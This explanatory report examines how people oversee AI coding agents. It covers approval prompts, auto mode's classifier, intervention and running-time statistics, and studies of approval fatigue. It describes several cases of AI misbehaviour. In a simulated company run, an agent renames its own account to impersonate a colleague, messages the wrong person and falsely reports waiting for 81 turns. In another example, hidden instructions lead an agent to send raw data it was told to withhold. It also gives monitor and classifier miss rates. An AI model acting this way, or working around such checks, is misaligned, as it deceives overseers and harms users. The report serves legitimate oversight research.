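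Interventions leave a clearer record, but their number falls both when the agent makes fewer mistakes and when the supervisor pays less attention. Many are also unrelated to mistakes. Anthropic used its model Claude to sort 500,000 interruptions of Claude Code by cause. In the largest group (32%), the person supplied missing context or corrections. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the person already had enough help to carry on alone.

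A reviewed milestone is a stronger sign of checking, since a person has judged a piece of work. But milestones differ in size, so reviewing a report on a month's work counts the same as reviewing a single paragraph. Splitting the same work into smaller pieces also raises the count, even if the manager spends no more time reviewing it.

### One run, five densities

The unit of work used to measure the frequency of checks matters just as much. Wang and colleagues describe a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask its colleague Alex Turner for the location of a code repository, copy the repository and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The run ended after 22 minutes and 98 actions,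 without the agent copying the repository.

Only two of those actions changed anything outside the agent's own workspace: the renaming and the misdirected message. Nobody checked the run, but suppose a supervisor had checked it twice. The density would depend on the unit:

| Unit of agent work | Amount in this run | Density with two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 22 minutes | 5.5 per hour |
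| All actions | 98 | 1 per 49 actions |
| Actions before the waiting began | 17 | 1 per 8.5 actions |
| Human-equivalent time | 15 minutes (assumed) | 8 per hour |
| External changes | 2 | 1 per change |

Running time is simple to record, but it includes time spent waiting. In Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, a study of Claude Code use at companies, one agent ran for more than three hours because it was waiting for an automated process that tests and releases code. Parallel agents complicate the measure further, because ten agents working for an hour produce ten hours of running time, but their supervisor has only one hour to check them.

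Counting actions has different flaws. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated failures can turn a job of twenty operations into eighty. Two checks would then look four times sparser only because the agent was struggling. Opening a file also counts the same as deleting a database. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the tool calls it sampled from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, appeared irreversible. A person who checked only those calls would see eight in every thousand, but could still see every irreversible action.

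Human-equivalent time, which is how long people take to do the same task, stays the same when an agent gets faster or gets stuck, so it is the best unit for comparing different models on the same work. However, the result depends on whether the people timed already know the codebase. It also counts the whole task even when the agent completed none of it.

Counting external changes comes closest to measuring what mattered in this run. Both changes happened within the first 17 actions, so evenly spaced checks, after actions 49 and 98, would have come too late to prevent either. A check before each change could have caught everything that mattered, if the supervisor had noticed that the agent was renaming its own account and writing to the wrong person.

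Checks per external change is not a useful measure by itself for many other runs. Wang and colleagues also analysed 95 failed runs by other agent systems. None of these runs changed a shared or outside system, so their density per external change would be undefined. Yet 72 ended with a wrong output, which can still do harm when somebody relies on it. Deployers would cover more cases by reporting both external changes and human-equivalent time than by reporting either alone.

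### Many weak checks or a few strong ones

Effective density takes account of how well the checks work:

effective density = (n × c) / W

Here n is the number of checks, c is their catch rate (the share of errors in the reviewed material that a check detects), and W is the amount of agent work, in a stated unit.

In an invented example, one person approves 40 actions per agent-workday (eight hours of running time) and catches 5% of the bad ones, so the effective density is 40 × 0.05, or 2 per agent-workday. Another person checks a tenth as often, reviewing four milestones, but catches 80% of the errors in each, which gives a higher effective density of 4 × 0.8, or 3.2.

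The formula still overstates the value of the approvals, because a prompt shows one action while a milestone here covers a quarter of the day's work. If the agent makes ten errors, and each appears in one prompt and one milestone, the person approving actions catches half an error on average and the person reviewing milestones catches eight. With 100 prompts instead of 40, the approvals would have an effective density of 5, higher than the milestones, but would still catch only 5% of the errors. Effective density is therefore a fair comparison only between checks that cover similar amounts of work. For different kinds of check, the share of a session's errors that somebody caught is a better measure.

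Checks can also overlap by missing the same errors. The chance that two checks both miss an error is the first check's miss rate multiplied by the second's miss rate on the errors the first missed. If two reviewers each miss 20% of errors independently, together they miss 4%. Now suppose each still misses 20%, but both rely on the agent's summary and the second misses three-quarters of the errors the first missed. Together they miss 15%, although effective density is the same in both cases.

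Catching an error also achieves little unless the error is fixed. In 29 of the 95 failed runs, an agent, tool or automatic checker flagged a problem, but no response fully removed the error. Typically the agent changed its next step but kept working from the same mistaken assumption. Those runs had no human supervisors, and an AI model did the analysis, so the finding may not apply to human supervisors. Still, a supervisor who notices a problem and only types "try again" could easily get the same result.

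### Measures already in use

Anthropic calls turn duration, the time Claude Code works before it stops, an "imperfect proxy" for autonomy. Faster models and helper agents working in parallel shorten turns, while more ambitious requests lengthen them. The mix of users also changes as new people join. A steady average could therefore result from large changes that cancel out.

Interruptions per turn are hard to compare because turns vary in length. If a supervisor interrupts at random about once per hour of running time, roughly 1.7% of one-minute turns contain an interruption, but about 9.5% of six-minute turns do. The rate per turn rises nearly sixfold even though the supervisor behaves the same way.

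A newer study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), counts how many actions each human prompt sets off. The average was about ten, but some prompts set off more than 100. If every prompt counts as a check, this is the inverse of checkpoint density per action. A low density can be a good sign, since people who seemed expert at the task typically set off 12 actions per prompt, compared with five for novices, and succeeded more often. The study leaves out non-interactive sessions, which are a substantial share of use and probably the least supervised.

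*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of people who build agents, used a similar measure, the number of steps before a person intervenes. According to Wang and colleagues, 68% of the deployed systems ran for at most ten steps. The figure doesn't show what the systems could do in those steps.

Anthropic had Claude judge from the context of each tool call on its API whether a person was involved, and Claude found signs of human involvement in 73% of calls. Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes mistook text written by a person, such as a message the agent was moderating, for supervision. Anthropic therefore treats the estimates as an upper bound. This bound applies only to involvement visible in the call, because people may also review the work later, where Anthropic can't see them.

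Jellyfish Research measures supervision as the percentage of a turn during which a person is involved. Five minutes of attention is half of a ten-minute turn but only about 6% of a 90-minute one, so the percentage falls as turns get longer, even if people spend the same amount of time supervising. The data also don't distinguish an interruption from a message that adds context.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish figures on how well they oversee their own agents. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, every agent action at Anthropic passes through an automatic monitor before it runs. A second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* puts the flagged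 share at one or two transcripts per thousand. These figures imply that people see roughly one transcript in every one to two million through this channel. Coverage therefore ranges from complete when automatic checks are counted to close to zero when only human checks are, although staff presumably also look at the work of agents they run themselves.

### Proposals for measuring oversight

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes metrics for companies that use AI to do AI research. It defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. Checkpoint density relates only to the oversight the work gets, so if agents start making riskier decisions, the gap can widen while the density stays the same.

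Five of the metrics are especially relevant to human checks:

| Metric | What a company would record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Red-team experiments | Share of deliberate sabotage attempts that its oversight detects | Artificial setting; no evidence of how often AI systems would try this unprompted |
| High-stakes decisions | How AI contributed to decisions such as launching a training run, and what oversight it had | Staff may understate AI's role |
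| Time allocation | Time researchers spend reviewing AI output | Leaves out mental effort and the quality of the review |
| Defect retrospectives | Defects in samples of AI output, by level of review, and time until discovery | Companies may define defects and review differently |
| Permission lists | Which actions need human approval | Covers the rules and not what people do |

The defect figures come closest to what a deployer needs, because they can give both a catch rate and a detection delay for real work. Chan and colleagues expect these figures to take the most effort of the oversight metrics they recommend to companies. The figures also omit any error that nobody finds. Companies probably review their riskiest work most closely, so heavily reviewed work could show more defects than unreviewed work.

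Planted errors avoid both problems, because testers know how many there are and can assign them at random to different kinds of review. But planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones, so a company would need both kinds of evidence.

### What two deployers would need to report

Agents with almost identical accuracy can need very different amounts of checking. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 cases. In each case, an agent reads a patient's record and answers an audit question, such as whether the patient developed a kidney injury soon after a scan. The agent also states its confidence, and a rule decides which answers a clinician reviews. The researchers chose the cheapest rule that reached a target reliability, then tested it on held-out cases.

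Without human review, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach 76% accuracy, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed 29.6%. A likely reason is that Sonnet 5's stated confidence was a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

A low density of checks can mean either a good agent or a careless supervisor, so it is more informative to compare how much checking each system needs to reach the same reliability. This comparison is harder to make for long tasks. A correction halfway through changes what the agent does next, so researchers have to run or simulate the agent again under each checking rule instead of reusing old records.

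Two deployers who wanted to compare their systems would need to use the same tasks and report:

- The amount of work, in human-equivalent hours, tool calls, running time without waiting, and external changes, with irreversible ones counted separately.
- The number of checks people made, by type, and what triggered them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates real-time, scheduled and conditional monitoring.
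- The share of external changes that a person checked before they took effect.
- The catch rate for planted errors, and how many errors the testers planted.
- The median and longest detection delay, in both actions and minutes.
- The minutes people spent checking each task, and the share of tasks that ended with an acceptable result.

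## Are people checking agents less often?

People approve fewer of their agents' individual actions than they did in 2025, and agents at OpenAI and Anthropic now run for many more hours than their supervisors could watch. It is harder to tell whether people catch fewer mistakes as a result, because a supervisor who stops approving each step may watch the agent instead or read its work at the end. Most of the evidence comes from those two companies' own records.

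### Claude Code up to February 2026

Anthropic's February study of agent use drew on Claude Code sessions, which the company could follow from start to finish to see when people stepped in, and on a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API. The API sample covers thousands of customers' agents but shows only one action at a time. Claude classified the records because privacy rules prevented Anthropic's staff from reading them. The staff checked Claude's classifications against internal data where they could.

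The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months, so in at least half of all turns the person still got control back within a minute. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

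After mid-January the longest turns became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests that newcomers changed the average, since the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and that people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. The earlier rise was smooth, even when new models came out, so Anthropic infers that growing trust and ambition contributed along with better models. That seems likely, though people may also take weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out the effect of a release.

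Experienced users more often used full auto-approval, which lets an agent act without any prompts. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it about 20% of the time, compared with over 40% at 750 sessions. Anthropic interprets this as trust building up gradually, but adds that some people may have just been changing a default setting that asked them to approve every action.

The new and experienced users may also have differed from the start. The comparison covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions when the study came out had averaged about five a day or more. Suppose 20 of 100 newcomers switch off the prompts on their first day and all 20 keep using the tool, while only 30 of the other 80 do. The share with prompts off then rises from 20% of newcomers to 40% of those who stay, without anyone changing their habits. This is an extreme case, and trust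 probably accounts for part of the rise.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic takes this as a sign of active monitoring. But experienced users' turns are probably longer, and if they were a little under twice as long, that alone would explain the difference. Anthropic also says experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input.

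On the API, Claude found signs of human involvement in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. These estimates are upper bounds, so actual involvement may be lower. The figures compare kinds of task at one time, so they don't show a decline. But they imply that average involvement will fall if customers give agents more complex work, even if supervision of each kind of task stays the same.

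The study's figures on interventions over time cover only Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. This suggests that the agent needed less help, but less attentive staff could also have made the sessions look more successful than they were. Claude judged success from the session, where an error that nobody noticed can leave little trace.

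### Switching off the prompts

By June 2026, many people had chosen to stop answering permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips these prompts entirely. Among people who used Claude Code from the terminal, 49.5% had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Most of the rules were very broad. Anthropic says that 5% allowed any command and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. Allowing any Python program is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because a Python program can also delete files or send data.

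The share of sessions without prompts, 25%, falls between the February figures for new and experienced users, so it does not clearly show a rise since the winter. The growth in permissive rules is better evidence because Anthropic tracked the same measure over time.

Anthropic then made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, starting 14 August. If the reviewing model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the person. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the program goes back to asking for approval. In October Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other apps on these plans.

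Auto mode removes most human checks for users who had been answering prompts, but it adds an automatic check for those who had switched prompts off and so had none. It also stops applying the broadest permission rules, such as one that allows any Python program to run.

Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article about customers, that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Removing the prompts could by itself account for most of this increase. Before auto mode existed, Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, built his own version, which automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent the rest to a person. If only one action in ten needs a person, the average gap between prompts becomes ten times longer, even if the agent works as before.

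Users would have approved most of the prompts they no longer see. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts. They checked plans much more closely and rejected 39% of them. The few lost refusals could still matter a great deal, but people also miss dangerous actions when they do get a prompt, as most of the 1,053 paid testers in Anthropic's experiment did.

### More agents than anyone can watch

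At OpenAI, the clearest change is in how much agents run. Until June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for fewer hours in total than people worked. By mid-August, OpenAI counted 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The figure measures activity rather than the amount of research done.

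The October figure is higher but may not use the same definition. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks that take researchers* (2026) reports an average of 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that the increase began in May and that the average is per calendar day, including weekends. That equals about 8 per working day in a five-day week, which would make the increase since August about 2.6-fold. If the 5.7 is already per working day, the increase is about 1.8-fold.

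Inc. Russia, a business magazine, reports that in Anthropic's study of its own staff, agents' combined hours first exceeded human hours in March and were six times as high by August.

These ratios limit how much live supervision is possible. The last column of the table shows how much time a person could spend on each hour of agent running time if they did nothing else all day.

| Company and month (2026) | Agent hours per human working hour | Most attention possible per agent hour |
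|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May | 0.5 to 0.7 | the full hour |
| OpenAI, mid-August | 3.1 | 19 minutes |
| OpenAI, October | 5.7 to 8 | 7.5 to 10.5 minutes |
| Anthropic, March | just over 1 | just under an hour |
| Anthropic, August | about 6 | 10 minutes |

People have other work to do, so the real figures must be much lower. But a person can read a record faster than the agent produced it, and may not need to read all of it.

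The averages also hide large differences between people. OpenAI says that in October the median researcher's agent usage was worth $2,400 a day at its list prices, while usage at the 90th percentile was worth $23,000. If running time is nearly as uneven, a few heavy users account for much of the average, and a typical researcher has far fewer agent hours to supervise than the average in the table.

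Running several agents at once has become normal among OpenAI's researchers. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of them averaged daily peaks of at least four agents. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) adds that by mid-October over 10% were running at least 16. OpenAI's counts include helper agents that other agents start, so someone with four agents running may have made only one request and be waiting for one answer.

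People still step in often on long tasks. In September, OpenAI estimated that people had intervened at least once in over half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks during the previous six months. The estimate came from an AI classifier, covers only tasks whose outcome the classifier could establish, and counts interventions rather than checks. Agents now complete more of these tasks without help, but according to TechRadar they often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

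Inc. Russia reports that agents at Anthropic spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a human reply and that, according to the study, staff attention had become the main constraint. If the six-to-one ratio includes this waiting, agents were working for only about 1.2 hours per human hour, and live supervision would be much less limited than the table shows. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working day to read everything their agents produce, so most staff probably read only part of it.

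### Less oversight, or a different kind?

Some of the change comes from shifts in who uses agents and what they use them for. Anthropic found that the share of Claude Code sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% between October 2025 and April 2026, while the share spent on writing and data analysis grew from about 10% to 20%. The stable 45-second median is weak evidence that individual habits stayed the same, because so many new users were joining.

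A changing mix of users can't fully explain these trends. Agent running time in one OpenAI research organisation rose elevenfold in five months, far too much to put down to new staff. Approval prompts fell after August because of a product decision that affected new and experienced users alike.

Anthropic's explanation is that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent and stepping in when necessary. The interruption rates only weakly support this. Claude Code also brings people back into the work by stopping on its own, which it does more often than people interrupt it. In Anthropic's sample, 35% of these stops were to offer the user a choice between approaches and 11% were to ask for approval or confirmation. These checks depend on the agent recognising when it needs one, and Anthropic warns that the agent may stop at the wrong moments.

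Agents that run overnight also aren't monitored live. Zhou told Vorwerck that he started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m., leaving three proposed code changes for him to review. If the agent had gone wrong at 11 p.m., he would have found out in the morning at the earliest. This can be reasonable when the agent is improving a measurable score and nothing takes effect until someone approves it, but the supervision consists almost entirely of reviewing the result.

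Customers' accounts suggest people are saving their approvals for actions that affect others or are hard to undo. Zhou goes back to approving each comment when Claude reviews a colleague's code. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, verifies every tool call when he works on live infrastructure. Evan Magnussen, an engineering manager at Garner Health, has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. At Anthropic, according to The Rundown AI, Claude diagnosed, repaired and tested a broken data pipeline, then asked an engineer whether to deploy the fix. In these cases, checks per hour of running time could fall sharply while checks per external change stayed about the same.

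That is probably the best description of what careful users do, but Anthropic chose the three customers to promote the feature, and all three have unusually good engineering controls. The 43% of users with a rule like the one for Python were not reserving approval for particular risks, since that rule covers both harmless and destructive programs. Selective checking and inattention are both likely to be common, but neither company has published figures showing how common each is.

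Both companies also earn more when customers run agents for longer. Anthropic's view that models can handle more autonomy than people give them, and its advice against requiring approval for every action, would lead customers to delegate more. OpenAI's *the work now within reach*, an essay about the business value of AI, repeats the figure of 3.1 agent-workdays and describes how subscriptions and usage-based pricing let customers spend more. These incentives are a reason to be more cautious about the claim that people are still supervising effectively, because only the companies hold the detailed records needed to test it. They are not a reason to think the counts are false, and OpenAI's finding that most successful long tasks needed a person does little to help it sell agents.

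## Does approving each action catch dangerous ones?

People who approve an agent's actions one at a time let most dangerous ones through, at least when the dangerous request comes in the middle of other work and looks like the harmless requests before it. In an experiment that Anthropic published in August 2026, 910 of 1,053 testers approved a clearly dangerous command. Two smaller studies with fewer, clearer prompts had much better results. Human approval of each action can therefore be a useful check, but the usual approval prompts work poorly.

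### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic hired professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

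The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier, the AI model that reviews actions in place of a person, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands that came early in a session and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. The classifier did equally well at any point in a session.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

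| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed, so the testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Adding the testers' judgement to the classifier's would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

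The usual explanation for such results is approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve more actions. The fall in refusals from 17% to 5% fits that explanation, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest. But fatigue that builds up during a session can't be the main cause, because testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. If all testers had refused dangerous commands at that early rate, they would have refused about 179 instead of 143. Many probably arrived with the habit of clicking "yes", didn't understand the command, or saw no reason to care.

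The testers had little reason to care, because nothing of their own was at risk. A programmer who sees the same command aimed at their own company's database would probably look harder. Knowing they were being evaluated may have made the testers more careful, but they could easily have assumed they were being judged on their coding. The rate for people working on their own projects could be well above 13.6%, but the experiment can't show by how much.

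Anthropic also paid for the study and published it to support making auto mode the default. The dangerous commands were obvious and of a kind the classifier has written rules against, so its 89% result is probably higher than it would be for subtler commands. The testers should also have found obvious dangers easier to catch, which makes their result harder to dismiss.

The experiment also differs from real work because it planted one dangerous command in each session. In real work, a dangerous action usually arises from the task, for example when an agent misreads an instruction, and a person who has followed the task might notice the problem. Dangerous requests are probably also much rarer than one per session, which makes it harder to stay alert for them. The experiment gives no figure for how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

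Planted commands are still better evidence than approval rates such as the 97% for Claude Code's prompts, because careful and careless reviewers would both approve most prompts. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, even a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%.

### Fewer and clearer prompts

People did much better in two studies unconnected to Anthropic. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages. The 34 people who had to approve every action refused 59.6% of these and allowed 94.1% of the actions the day's tasks required.

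In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) studied requests that look harmless unless the reviewer knows what happened earlier. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. On its own, the request looks harmless because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary.

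In one study, researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and showed them one of four kinds of prompt. With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action cut this to 43.3%, and adding the user's original instructions and a complete log of earlier steps cut it to 32.5%. People approved 24.2% with the fourth prompt, which contained the same facts as the log but stated their combined consequence in a sentence.

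| Study and group | Prompts per person | Bad requests among them | Bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, paid testers | varied, over 50 for some | 1 | 13.6% |
| Yan, approving every action | 18 | 7 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 12 | 6 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, complete log | 12 | 6 | 67.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 12 | 6 | 75.8% |

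Much of the difference between Anthropic's result and the others probably comes from how the studies were set up. In the smaller studies, participants only had to judge requests, and one in every two or three was bad. Anthropic's testers also had code to write, and they saw one bad request among many. Ordinary use of a coding agent is closer to Anthropic's set-up in both respects.

The evidence that better information helps is stronger than the evidence for any particular layout. The last improvement, from showing the log to stating the consequence, could be due to chance, since the uncertainty range runs from 20 points better to 4 points worse. Decisions also took longer, with a median of 16 seconds for the short description and 33 seconds for the stated consequence. At that rate, answering 100 prompts a day would take about 28 minutes longer. Approvals of legitimate requests also fell slightly,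 from 91.7% to 85.8%.

Cutting the number of prompts did not make Yan's participants more careful. A second group saw only ten prompts, because a model had already allowed eight routine actions. Seven of those ten were overreach, and people approved 46% of these seven, compared with 40% of the overreach in the group that saw every prompt. A third group wrote standing rules in advance for four kinds of action. They chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the overreach.

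Eighteen prompts may be too few to tire anyone, so the study offers little evidence about what happens after hundreds. Some approvals were also reasonable. Most people let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to, but only a fifth of the first group let it post publicly that the user was travelling.

### Approval in ordinary work

Developers who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others, 67% said so, a difference too small to mean much. An action such as reading a password file may leave no trace in the finished code, so even a careful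 code review may miss it.

Developers who were aware of the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who didn't know of one. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for how often and how long people had used agents. The figures are self-reported and the sample doesn't represent all developers, but people rarely exaggerate their own carelessness, so the true figures are unlikely to be much lower.

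Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because people may approve out of fatigue. Software that offers to remember an approval may therefore save a choice the user made because they were tired of being asked. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code users have either skipped permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command, a typed instruction to the computer. Some of those clicks will have been considered decisions, while others will have been made just to stop the prompts.

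Many prompts are also hard to judge, even for someone who reads them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports about agents and users' files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions run without prompts. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine whatever the script contains.

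To measure harm in real use, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded how severe the harm was in each session and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live business database. The rate was 2.4% for auto mode sessions, and auto mode also had the lower rate at every level of severity.

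Users chose their own mode, so the comparison was not randomised. Anthropic was also advising people to keep reviewing high-stakes infrastructure carefully themselves, so the manual sessions may have included more work that could cause serious damage.

The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so they depend on what gets flagged. Suppose that in each mode, ten of 10,000 sessions caused serious harm, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions in total, the harmful shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though both modes caused serious harm equally often. The comparison is better evidence that manual approval fails in real work than that auto mode fails less often.

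### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode lets actions run without review if they only read files or if a user's narrow permission rules allow them. It also lets edits to files inside the project go ahead, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. The classifier reviews everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, auto mode's classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it reasons about the action before making a final decision. In a test on Anthropic employees' sessions, this second step cut the share of harmless actions blocked from 8.5% to 0.4%, but it also let more dangerous actions through. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent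 can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision.

A blocked agent is told why. After repeated blocks, the person makes the decisions again, or the program stops if the agent is running with nobody to ask.

The classifier's catch rate depends heavily on the test. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) does not give permission to overwrite the project's shared history.

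*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on requests that were deliberately vague about what the agent could touch, and auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous actions. Over a third of the actions that changed something were edits to project files, which auto mode's classifier doesn't check. Among the rest, the classifier still missed 70% of the dangerous actions and blocked 32% of the harmless ones.

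Ji and colleagues stress that ordinary use is very different from the workload they tested in April, and Anthropic has strengthened the classifier since then. In a later trial with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. A person should still have an advantage on vague requests, since the user knows what they meant. The 1,053-tester experiment didn't test this, because its commands were clearly dangerous whatever the user wanted.

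The software developer Simon Willison objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* (March 2026) that a safeguard built on an AI model may not give the same answer every time. He prefers a sandbox, a closed-off environment in which fixed rules limit the files and network connections an agent can reach.

In August Willison accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts, but noted that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He worries more about prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads. In a test Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 such attacks succeeded against its newest models in auto mode, but Willison wanted more independent confirmation. Later that month, his *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026) described an outside researcher's claim to have found an attack that usually got past auto mode.

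A sandbox limits the damage even when neither a person nor a model recognises the danger, but it can't protect anything the agent needs to reach to do its job.

Anthropic still recommends that people review an agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on. Its engineers had written earlier that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for anyone who was carefully approving every action. This advice is consistent with the experiment, which measured how people approve by habit, but it depends on people being able to review carefully when it matters. The smaller studies give some evidence that they can, if they see the consequences of the action and have little else to do at the time. Claude Code users' much higher rejection rate for plans also suggests that they look harder at some requests than others.

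### Does supervising agents make people worse at it?

A rested supervisor may still lack the skill to judge what an agent is doing. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of agents wears down the abilities people need to supervise them.

The idea goes back to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". As a machine takes over the routine work, the operator gets less practice and loses track of what is going on, but still has to step in when the machine fails. Those failures tend to happen in the rare and difficult cases that need the most skill. Bainbridge noted the concern that automated systems run by former manual operators were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) applies this passage to security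 staff who rely on AI.

Mitchell and colleagues raise a risk that Bainbridge's machines didn't pose, though they haven't observed it. Companies can use approvals as a sign of success when they train or evaluate models. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training could push agents to produce more of it, which would make later approvals even less careful.

*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) draws its evidence for skill loss mostly from other kinds of work. Studies of automation and AI use report weaker critical thinking, less vigilance and heavier reliance on the machine's suggestions. In one early experiment, people who wrote essays with an AI model showed less brain connectivity, but this is only distant evidence that reviewers would miss a dangerous command. The paper also cites research on pilots and endoscopists, which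 is more relevant because it concerns trained professionals. One study concluded that flight-deck automation erodes airline pilots' fine-motor flying skills, and another examined the risk that doctors lose skill after using AI in colonoscopies. But flying by hand is a physical skill, and it may fade differently from the judgement needed to assess a command.

Studies of people using agents offer more evidence of shortcuts than of lost skills. Interviews with experienced developers found that they treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) points out that people may also keep approving actions while paying only superficial attention. Anthropic's experiment followed each tester for only one session, so it can show attention fading but not skill fading. The difference matters because a break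 can restore attention, while skill requires practice doing the work without the agent.

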